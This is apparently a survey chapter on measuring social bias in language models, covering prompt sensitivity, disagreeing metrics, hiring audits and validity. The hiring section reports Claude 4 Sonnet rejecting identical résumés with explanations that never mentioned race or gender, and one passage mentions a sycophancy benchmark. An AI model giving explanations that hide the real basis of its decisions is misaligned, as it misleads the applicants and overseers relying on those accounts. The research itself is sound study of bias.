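Some tests ask for a rating instead of a choice between people. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, asked models to rate the intelligence of the people who live in 2,000 places around the world, on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. They tested decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Their bias score is

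B = ρ × MAD × α²

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation between the ratings and infant mortality, which is a proxy for poor living conditions. MAD is the mean absolute deviation of the ratings from their average, and α is the share of questions that the model answers. A negative score means that the model gives lower ratings to places with worse conditions.

GPT-6 Luna had a score close to zero for intelligence. In a smaller test with 500 place names, its ρ was −0.62, its MAD was 0.10 and it answered 88% of the questions, which gives a score of −0.62 × 0.10 × 0.88² = −0.05. Another model, Jev-1.14, scored −0.90 × 0.70 × 1² = −0.63. GPT-6 Luna looks about 13 times less biased, mainly because it rated almost every place about 5.0, but it still tended to rate poorer places lower.

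Whether this matters depends on how someone uses the ratings. A difference of 0.1 on a ten-point scale would hardly affect a decision based on the rating itself, but a program that sorts places by rating would reproduce most of the pattern. The formula also gives a model a lower bias score when it refuses to answer. If a model answers only half of the questions, its score falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, even if the ratings it does give are just as biased.

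Wongso and colleagues then reworded the prompt in four ways. For Jev-1.14 with place names, their figures for ρ and MAD give these bias scores:

| Prompt | ρ | MAD | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.90 | 0.70 | −0.63 |
| Introduction reworded | −0.89 | 0.74 | −0.66 |
| "Intelligence" paraphrased | −0.83 | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.86 | 0.95 | −0.82 |
| Scale reversed | −0.87 | 0.33 | −0.29 |

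Jev-1.14's ranking of the places correlated about equally strongly with infant mortality under every prompt. But its bias score was almost three times as high with the five-point scale as with the reversed scale, because the ratings were more spread out. Part of that spread arose because neighbouring ratings on the five-point scale are about 2.5 points apart after conversion. GPT-6 Luna's results were less stable. Reversing the scale changed its ρ from −0.62 to −0.01 when the prompts used place names, and raised its refusal rate from 10% to 61% when they used coordinates.

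### Changes in language and framing

Other studies from 2026 also found that prompts changed the size of a bias more than its direction. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested 16 models in English, Chinese and Russian. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences that contained enough information to determine the correct answer. For example, if a country's funding claims fail its partners' checks, the model should call the country "not credible", whichever country is named.

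The models tended to judge right-wing politicians and non-Western countries more harshly in English, Chinese and Russian. The average size of the bias was 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. Russian names did no better when the prompts were in Russian, with an average score of −0.031, compared with 0.001 in English. Including worked examples or using numbers as answer labels made the biases slightly larger.

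Despite the gap in average scores between the languages, a name may shift the score within a typical sentence as much in Chinese as in English. Elbouanani and colleagues divide each score by the spread of scores for that sentence, then average over about 1,000 sentences per task. If they calculated the spread separately for each language, a low average mainly means that a name has a less consistent effect from sentence to sentence.

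Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a different kind of bias, models' tendency to give kinder and more socially acceptable survey answers than people do. In three models, switching between English and Chinese changed the size of this tendency but never its direction. The tendency was strongest when the model answered for itself, weaker when it played a person, and weakest when it predicted that person's answer.

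These directions are probably stable because each study averages over hundreds of questions and the biases are fairly strong. A weak bias could change sign more easily. Gemini's English score on BanglaBBQ fell from 0.148 to 0.044, and a similar drop could plausibly have taken a model that started at 0.05 below zero. Seshadri and colleagues found that small changes to a template could reverse the direction of a bias in older models.

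Rewording a prompt can change how models rank even when the direction of the bias stays the same. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) found in *Moral Safety in LLMs* that models made harmful decisions 4.4 percentage points more often when they had to work out a person's gender and race from a puzzle instead of reading them in a label. The ranking of the models also changed.

### Bias scores for generated text

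A multiple-choice test can push a model towards an answer that it wouldn't give in its own words. Gan and colleagues had the models choose an option and explain the choice. They then used three language models to judge whether the explanation supported the stereotype. The choice and the explanation didn't match in 34.2% of 7,959 responses, and in nearly all of these, the model chose the stereotyped option but gave an explanation that didn't support the stereotype.

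In tests of open-ended generation, such as BOLD, the model continues a text about a social group and a classifier rates the continuation. This avoids forced choices but makes the score depend on the prompts, the classifier and the sampling settings. Cao and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone can triple GPT-2's share of negative continuations.

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, compared three tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-2 and versions of OPT and Pythia. The tests were BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, which was designed to count hurtful words. They measured how toxic the continuations were for each group and added up each group's distance from the average over all groups. If the toxicity rates for three religions are 2%, 3% and 7%, the average is 4% and the bias score is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 points.

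The tests agreed poorly. Pearson's coefficient was 0.3 for gender bias, between HolisticBias and HONEST, and 0.18 for religious bias, between HolisticBias and BOLD. Zayed and colleagues give six reasons why such tests may disagree:

- Their prompts have different grammatical structures.
- They use different words for the same thing.
- The prompts come from different sources, some closer to a model's training data than others.
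- They define bias differently, for example by toxicity or by hurtful words.
- Some prompts are more likely than others to provoke a hurtful answer.
- They cover different groups. For gender, BOLD has only American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also includes transgender and non-binary people.

The difference in definitions can't explain the low correlations here, because Zayed and colleagues had already used the same measure of toxicity for all three tests. Using the same groups in each test raised the correlation. This correction is sensible because a researcher can justify it without knowing how it will affect the results.

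### Choosing prompts that make the tests agree

Zayed and colleagues also proposed a method called CAIRO to make the tests agree more closely:

1. Three language models (ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Mistral) write five paraphrases each of a test's prompts, which gives 15 paraphrased versions.
2. The researcher combines the original prompts with different selections of these paraphrases.
3. Each test scores all ten models with each combination.
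4. The researcher keeps the combinations for which the scores from the different tests correlate best.

This raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.90 for gender and from 0.18 to 0.98 for religion. But a search like this would find some high correlations even between unrelated tests. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven of 15 paraphrases. If each of two tests can use a different seven, there are more than 41 million pairs of combinations, all compared on the same ten models.

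The published p-values of 0.0009 and 0.00006 don't appear to account for this search. Among 41 million independent comparisons of unrelated scores, thousands would have a positive correlation with a p-value below 0.0009. The real combinations share many prompts, so they are far from independent and the problem is smaller than it would be with independent comparisons. Still, readers can't interpret the p-values as if the researchers had tested a single pair.

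The average over all combinations, which is more informative because it involves no selection, did not improve as the number of paraphrases grew. If the tests measured the same bias and differed only because of random effects of wording, averaging over more wordings should have brought their scores closer together.

Even a genuine correlation wouldn't show that the tests are valid. All three used the same toxicity classifier, so if it wrongly rates harmless sentences about Muslims as toxic, the tests could agree because that error affects them all. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that correlated metrics may still measure the wrong thing.

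Researchers could check CAIRO by choosing the prompts using some models and calculating the correlation on others. If the correlation stayed near 0.9, the selected prompts would at least measure something consistent. To find out whether they measure bias, researchers would need an outside standard, such as models trained on text with a known amount of bias, as in Schröder and colleagues' experiment. The choice of prompts affects which models rank as most biased, since only two of the top five before the selection were still in the top five afterwards.

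## Short bias tests compared with realistic tasks

BBQ is an extrinsic test because it scores a model's answers, but few people would ask a chat model to guess whether an unknown girl or boy is bad at maths. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, call such questions "trick tests". They recommend RUTEd (Realistic Use and Tangible Effects) evaluations instead, which measure bias in tasks that people really use models for and that could affect someone. They gave the same models both kinds of test to find out whether a short test can replace realistic ones.

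### Half a sentence or a whole story

The short test comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. For each of the 40 occupations in WinoBias, the researchers gave the model a prompt such as "accountant is". They separately added up the probabilities of 11 male next words, including "he" and "boy", and 11 female ones, then rescaled the two totals to sum to 1.

In the realistic tasks, the model writes a longer text about someone with one of these occupations. Lum and colleagues asked for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, descriptions of imaginary customers ("personas") for product design, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation. A text counts as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns are male.

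Every test therefore gives a male share m and a female share f for each occupation, from which Lum and colleagues calculate three scores:

- Neutrality is the average of |m − f|, the distance from an even split.
- Skew is the average of m − f, which is positive if the model leans male overall.
- Stereotype is the average difference between the share for the gender that is more common in the occupation and the share for the other gender.

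Suppose model A writes about women in 80% of its texts on nurses and about men in 90% of its texts on carpenters, while model B always writes about women.

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Model B is more biased than model A by neutrality and less biased by stereotype.

Lum and colleagues tested nine models but had no access to the word probabilities of GPT-4 and Mixtral. The main comparison therefore covers the other seven, three sizes of Llama 2 and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the short test and each realistic task.

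| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. But with seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.6 about 70% of the time. The results give no reason to trust the short test, but they are only weak evidence that it is useless.

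Lum and colleagues also checked whether the short test picks the right model. Among the three Llama models, it rated the 13B version least biased on all three scores, but only three of the nine realistic results agreed, as many as expected by chance. Among all seven models, its choice matched none of the nine results, though a random choice would also have a 25% chance of missing all nine. Another weakness of the method is that it treats the most negative skew as the least biased, so model B in the example would count as the least biased. The correlations don't have this problem. In the first version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) used WinoBias for the short stereotype test and reached the same conclusion.

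Results from the realistic tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another. Across all nine models, the average correlations were 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises. Making a test more realistic therefore doesn't make its results apply to other uses. Lum and colleagues warn that even an English teacher shouldn't choose a model based only on the study's English exercise results, and should test the model on the exact use the teacher has in mind.

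The short test does better at showing which occupations a model associates with men or women. For the three Llama models, Lum and colleagues reworded every prompt in ten ways and compared the 40 occupations. When scores were averaged over the wordings, the correlation in skew between the short test and the realistic tasks ranged from 0.33 to 0.66, and all nine correlations were statistically significant. The paper describes its correlations across occupations as mostly close to zero, but that description fits neutrality better than skew. However, the correlations between a single wording of one test and the average for the other are much lower and sometimes negative, and it is hard to see how both sets of figures could be right.

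As in Sivakumar and colleagues' experiment, the tests' results agree more closely on the pattern of stereotypes within a model than on which model is most biased.

### Word associations in models that pass direct tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the opposite problem, that a model can do well on the usual tests and still make biased decisions. GPT-4 chose "not enough info" for 98% of the BBQ questions with ambiguous contexts. It also wrote about different groups with similar sentiment on BOLD, and treated people almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

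Their word association test adapts the Implicit Association Test, on which WEAT is also based, to models whose internal vectors are secret. The prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two names or group labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. If N(a, A) is the number of words from list A that the model gives to label a, the score is

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

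The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

A score of 1 is less extreme than it looks, because the model writes the whole list in one answer and may continue the pattern it began with. This could explain why the words split so cleanly, but not why they so often split in the stereotyped direction.

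In the decision test, the model invents profiles of two people and then divides two tasks or jobs between them. For example, Julia and Ben are running a workshop on weddings and one on management, and the model suggests who should lead each one. Choosing Ben for management once would not prove bias, so Bai and colleagues looked for a tendency over many prompts.

The association test used 33,600 prompts on eight models, including GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and three versions of Llama 2, and covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Both the association test and the decision test found statistically significant biases for 19 of the 21. The published t statistic for associations, 76.39, implies an average score of 76.39 / √33,600 = 0.42 standard deviations above zero. For decisions, the average was 0.22 standard deviations above an even split. If each decision counts as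 either 0 or 1, about 61% went against the marginalised group. GPT-4 tended to recommend people with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for lower-status jobs.

To find out whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tests in the same prompt. When the association score was 1 point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high (95% confidence interval about 2.1 to 3.4). If GPT-4 made such a decision half the time when the score was 0, it would do so about 73% of the time when the score was 1. This is strong evidence that an association test can help predict what a model does. A WEAT score from OpenAI's embedding models also predicted the decisions, but less well. In older applications, WEAT had mostly failed to predict bias.

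Part of the link may come from putting both tests in one prompt. If GPT-4 has just written "Julia" next to "wedding", that answer may make it more likely to choose her for the wedding workshop. This effect probably isn't the whole explanation, because the embedding scores come from separate models and can't be affected by the prompt. The two tests also concern the same stereotypes and often use the same words. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the decisions less realistic, but argue that closely matched tests should predict better. Katô and Miyao's results for WEAT in coreference resolution support this argument.

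The evidence is weaker for comparing models. Larger models had stronger associations, but the bias in their decisions was not clearly related to their size. The regression shows that GPT-4 made more biased decisions after more biased associations, but it does not show that models with higher association scores discriminate more.

The size of the bias also depends on whether the model compares people. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, with yes or no as the answer. These figures appear to be the shares of "yes":

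| | Favourable task | Unfavourable task |
|---|---|---|
| Person from a marginalised group | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Other person | 0.93 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 now gave favourable tasks to both groups about equally often, but it was still much more likely to give unfavourable ones to people from marginalised groups. When two people must split two tasks, one person always gets the worse task, so even a slight preference affects the result.

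### A company's details added to a résumé

In a résumé audit, researchers send employers applications that differ only in details such as the name, and compare how often each gets a positive reply. Earlier audits that put a language model in the employer's place found that telling it not to discriminate removed most bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still works when the prompt looks more like a real vacancy.

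The study used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names and pronouns. For each one, the model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over all four. The realistic version added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

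| Prompt | Models | Gap in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | All | Close to zero |
| With details from Meta, yes or no | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
| With details from Meta, yes or no | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| With details from Meta, short reasoning first | The same three | None measurable |
| With details from Meta, short reasoning first, top 10% only | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returned |

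Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those statements. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

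The gap may have grown partly because the simple test was too easy to pass. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. If almost everyone gets an interview, a small advantage rarely changes the outcome. Suppose candidates' scores follow a normal distribution and a Black-sounding name adds a fixed bonus. A gap of 2 points at 87% acceptance would then grow to nearly 4 points at 40%. The actual gap was 11 points, so greater selectivity explains only part of the increase.

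The added text also made the prompts much longer. Karvonen and Marks didn't report a control with irrelevant text of the same length, so the length may matter more than the company's details. The result is worrying for developers either way, since real prompts are often long.

Reading a model's reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" and described her government experience as transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and gave that experience as one of its reasons. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations for 63 résumés where the model's decision depended on the candidate's race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender.

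Removing the names wouldn't fully solve the problem. When the résumés were anonymous but mentioned an alumni group, models favoured members from historically Black colleges such as Howard over members from colleges such as Georgetown. Karvonen and Marks had more success with a relative of projection debiasing. They found the direction that separates the model's internal vectors for two groups, then moved every vector to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

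v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the unit-length direction and b is the midpoint. The method kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all the open models tested, including the gaps linked to colleges. Success was measured by the decisions, so the result doesn't depend on a bias score that the method sets to zero.

### Opposite findings in hiring audits

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a larger audit of 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They matched invented candidates to 6,006 real job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded white or Black. Each model received one profile at a time and answered yes or no to offering the candidate a phone interview.

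GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, gave different answers for the two names in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. This is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while the later models favoured women or neither gender.

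| Audit | Model's task | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Divide two jobs or tasks between two people | White people get higher-status jobs | Men get management |
| Karvonen and Marks, simple | Accept or reject one candidate | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic | Accept or reject one candidate | Favours Black candidates | Favours women |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Accept or reject one candidate | Favours white candidates | Favours men |
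| Gao and colleagues, later models | Accept or reject one candidate | Favours Black candidates or neither group | Favours women or neither gender |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after pretraining. This is plausible, but their evidence for the older generation comes from one model. Changes in training also can't explain why Bai and colleagues' results differ from those of Karvonen and Marks, because both studies included GPT-4o. Bai and colleagues report that it had stereotyped biases similar to GPT-4's, while Karvonen and Marks found that it favoured Black candidates.

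The difference in tasks is a better explanation for those results. Bai and colleagues' test measures which person gets which job, and both people get one. Karvonen and Marks's test measures who gets an interview. A model could accept Black applicants slightly more often than white applicants for every job and still give the executive post to a white applicant and the secretarial one to a Black applicant when it has to assign both. The two results don't contradict each other, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of GPT-4o.

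Gao and colleagues found that most later models favoured Black candidates even without an instruction against bias. Overcorrection in response to such instructions therefore probably doesn't fully explain why Karvonen and Marks's models also favoured Black candidates. The gaps Gao and colleagues found were much smaller, perhaps because their prompts named the company and location but didn't describe the company's culture or ask for only the best candidates.

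Other audits differ in further ways:

- **The job advertisement.** *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) contrasts several audits that found models favouring women with a study of ChatGPT by Sivakaminathan and Musi. In that study, advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it assessed candidates.
- **The kind of answer.** According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a large experiment that asked for scores found higher ones for women but lower ones for Black men with similar qualifications. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an audit of systems that search for matching résumés, which found many of the racial and gender disparities known from older hiring software.
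- **The material.** In India, *Can AI Judge You?* contrasts a study in which models shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names with another that changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.
- **The applicants.** *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) masks personal information in real résumés and uses measures based on "adverse impact", which compare how often different groups get selected. A gap in such a test can come from differences between the résumés, whereas swapping names isolates the effect of the name.

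The order of candidates can also create a false result. Suppose a model compares a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, and it chooses whoever is listed first 60% of the time. If the tester always lists the woman first, she will appear to have a 20-point advantage. Testers usually correct for this by running every comparison in both orders. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and preferences for one position were about as large as the demographic effects being studied.

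None of these audits covers bias that appears only after a model has made many decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can acquire new biases by exploring, which a test made of unrelated decisions would miss.

### Near-perfect scores in model releases

Developers have used short tests like these to describe their own models. Lum and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google had tested PaLM 2 with BBQ and Anthropic had done the same with its Claude models. In its 2023 model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic presented the change in BBQ results from Claude 1 to Claude 2 as an improvement.

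Such a comparison is less informative as accuracy approaches the maximum. Because BBQ multiplies the ambiguous bias score by the error rate, a model with 98% accuracy must score between −0.02 and 0.02, even if all its mistakes fit the stereotype. Two models with scores this close to zero may still differ greatly on tasks that require them to name someone. GPT-4 had 98% accuracy in Bai and colleagues' test but still tended to give the management workshop to Ben.

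A model with a high BBQ score rarely guesses from a stereotype when the question lacks the necessary information and "not enough info" is one of the answers. This is useful to know because people sometimes ask questions that cannot be answered from the text. BBQ can also help a developer detect a serious problem in a new version. If accuracy fell from 98% to 80%, the developer would have good reason to investigate before releasing it. But to find out how the model treats job applicants, the developer would need to test it with the vacancies, instructions and kind of decision that employers will give it.

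## Comparing fairness results across papers

Most experiments on bias scores change one part of a test at a time, but two published papers usually differ in several parts at once. Before comparing their scores, a reader should check at least the following.

| What to check | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Notion of bias | GPT-4o gave white people the higher-status jobs in one test and favoured Black applicants for interviews in another |
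| Groups | For gender, BOLD covers only actors and actresses, while HolisticBias includes transgender and non-binary people |
| Word lists or prompts | "Surgeon" leans male with (she, he) and female with (woman, man) |
| Dataset composition | Balancing a test set by gender reversed the sign of a precision score |
| Formula | A sum of gaps over 28 occupations is 28 times their average |
| Decoding settings | A higher temperature tripled GPT-2's share of negative completions |
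| Model version | Mistral's average bias on WinoBias was 41% before training to follow instructions and 34% afterwards |
| Number of runs | Asked the same question three times, chat models changed their answer in 6% of cases |

Papers often omit the last item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which concerns benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three runs of each test because a single run can't reveal its own random error. A downloaded word embedding gives the same score every time, but Du and colleagues point out that this is only because everyone who downloads it gets the result of the same random start.

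The safest comparisons are between models that one paper tested in the same way, because this removes many, but not all, of the differences in testing.

### Three models and four wordings

Suppose researchers test three models with four wordings of the same questions. These invented scores are percentages of stereotyped answers:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
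| Model A | 10 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 13 |
| Model B | 12 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Model C | 15 | 9 | 17 | 11 | 13 |

B scores 2 points higher than A with every wording. But if one paper reports only A's score of 14 with wording 2, and another reports only B's score of 12 with wording 1, A looks 2 points more biased than B.

Wording 2 adds 4 points to both A's and B's scores, compared with wording 1. A shift like this cancels out when both models get the same wording. A reader could also correct for it across papers if both papers had tested the same reference model. If the reference model scores 20 with wording 1 and 24 with wording 2, A is 10 points below it and B is 8 points below it, which restores the right order.

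A and C have the same mean, but C scores 5 points higher than A with wordings 1 and 3 and 5 points lower with wordings 2 and 4. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and wording. A reference model can't correct for it, because the wording affects each model differently. If wordings 1 and 3 ask for a quick choice and the other two ask for an explanation, C is worse than A for one purpose and better for the other, which a user may need to know but can't tell from the equal means.

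Real interactions can be larger than this. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on BBQ and three other safety benchmarks. He compared direct questions with a set-up that splits each question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On one of the three other benchmarks, which measures how often a model avoids telling users what they want to hear, the set-up lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. An average over those two models would show almost no effect.

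### How many wordings are enough

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory from the early 1970s, separates real differences between models from differences that depend on the test. Its main result is the generalizability coefficient:

G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_interaction / n)

Here σ²_model is the variance between the models' true averages over all suitable wordings, σ²_interaction is the variance from interactions and random error, and n is the number of wordings. G is 1 if the differences between models' average scores are entirely real and 0 if they come entirely from interactions and random error. According to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a G of 0.80 is enough for decisions about individual models and 0.70 is enough for decisions about groups.

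The formula leaves out shifts that affect all models equally, so it applies only when every model gets the same wordings. If each paper chooses its own, the variance of the shifts counts as error too:

G_abs = σ²_model / [σ²_model + (σ²_shift + σ²_interaction) / n]

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also distinguishes a relative coefficient from an absolute one. The table below uses invented variances of 4 for the models, 8 for interactions and 12 for shifts. The last column is 1.96 × √(2σ²_interaction / n), a formula from *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Two equally biased models that get the same wordings would differ by more than this amount only about 5% of the time.

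| Wordings per model | G, same wordings | G_abs, different wordings | Smallest detectable difference, same wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 7.8 points |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 3.9 points |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 2.8 points |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 2.0 points |

With eight shared wordings, the comparison is reliable enough for a decision about one model. With eight different wordings in each paper, it isn't.

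Adding questions can't replace adding wordings. If a model happens to do badly with one wording, a thousand more questions in that wording will only measure the bad result more precisely. *Ask Which, Not How Good* similarly argues that adding items can't remove every kind of error from benchmarks that use a language model as a judge.

G depends on the models as well as the test. It is 1 for A and B alone, because the difference between them never changes. Adding C lowers the estimate to 0, because the three means differ by less than we would expect from the interaction alone. This means that the wordings can't reliably rank these three models, not that the wordings themselves became worse.

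A low G can also mean that the models are nearly equal. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one safety measure had a G of only 0.60 because almost every model scored near the maximum, rather than because the raters disagreed. The same could happen with BBQ now that some models answer nearly all its ambiguous questions correctly.

Estimates based on a few models are very uncertain. Gringras calculated a G of 0.251 for the combined score on his four benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The benchmarks take the place of wordings here. *AI Cartography* (2026) explains that interactions between model and benchmark count as error because they change the models' ranks from one benchmark to the next. If G were exactly 0.251, reaching 0.80 would take about 48 similar benchmarks, but the interval is so wide that the real number could be far higher or lower.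 Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a model on the basis of a single combined safety score.

A high coefficient can also mislead. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) warns that keeping the prompt fixed inflates reliability, because the interaction then counts as a real difference. In the example with invented variances, suppose 7 of the 8 units of interaction variance come from the wording and 1 comes from random variation between runs. A paper that repeats one wording would find a reliability of (4 + 7) / (4 + 7 + 1) = 0.92, but the coefficient for a new wording is still 0.33.

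Averaging results across prompt wordings also makes sense only if the wordings ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. It recommends separately reporting the effects of other choices, such as temperature. Answer format can have a large effect on scores. When Gringras removed the answer options from BBQ, the average score rose by 4.8 points, and one model's score on a bias benchmark can rise from 90% to 99% with this change. However, a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so the change in scoring may account for part of the difference.

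### Why averaging cannot make a test valid

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. If each measurement is the true height plus a random error, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But if the ruler also adds 2 cm every time, the average approaches the true height plus 2 cm.

Errors can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research showing that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men overstate it more. Averaging thousands of profiles would therefore give a precise but exaggerated estimate of the height difference between men and women. Similarly, adding more prompts won't correct a bias score if the classifier that rates the answers is biased. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, describes random errors as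 a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

Fairness is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Jacobs and Wallach recommend an approach from the social sciences called measurement modelling. Researchers first define the construct, which is the thing they want to measure, then state how it relates to something observable and test the assumptions behind that link.

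Some American healthcare programs choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs cost the most. But Black patients often had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one program selected were Black. The selection would have been unfair even if the program had predicted costs perfectly.

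Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity. Applied to bias scores, they lead to questions like these:

| Aspect | Question about a bias score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible, or does "bull" come out as female? |
| Content validity | Does the test cover what the paper means by bias, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with trusted measures of the same bias? |
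| Discriminant validity | Does the score partly reflect something else, such as word frequency? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes, such as error gaps in an application? |
| Hypothesis validity | Can it help to answer questions about bias, such as whether training makes it worse? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the score to make decisions? |

No single test can show whether a metric is valid, and validity is a matter of degree. Agreement between metrics can give false confidence if they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of programs that predict crime from arrests. The programs' scores would probably agree with one another, but they would all miss crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

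Jacobs and Wallach also argue that ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS were defending different ideas of fairness, so better measurement could not have resolved their dispute.

### Papers that do not define bias

Readers can't judge whether a test is valid if the paper never says what the test is supposed to measure. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP and found that 16% gave only a vague reason for studying it, or none. Papers also often used methods that didn't match their motives. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of jobs, credit or other resources, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

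The papers also used the same term for different things. "Racial bias" could mean that African American names lie close to unpleasant words in an embedding, or that a program rates tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first concerns the people a text mentions and the second concerns the people who write it, so a debiasing method could fix one and leave the other unchanged.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why, and to learn from the communities affected. They also argue that demeaning or stereotyped portrayals are harmful whether or not they lead to unfair hiring. This is a good argument against judging every metric by how well it predicts error gaps. But it doesn't justify using WEAT to measure harm, since people see search results and chatbot answers rather than distances between vectors.

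Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, tried to build bias metrics by measurement modelling. They define social bias as the difference between the associations a researcher observes and a chosen set of reference associations. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure how strongly a concept is associated with each group, for example by counting passages.
2. Divide by the total to get a share for each group.
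3. Add up the distances between these shares and the reference shares.

Suppose 80 of 100 passages about nurses associate them with women and 20 with men. If the reference is an equal split, the bias is |0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.6. If the reference is a workforce in which 90% of nurses are women, it is |0.8 − 0.9| + |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.2. The text links nursing to women too strongly by the first standard and not strongly enough by the second. Two papers could therefore analyse the same text correctly and disagree about the direction of its bias.

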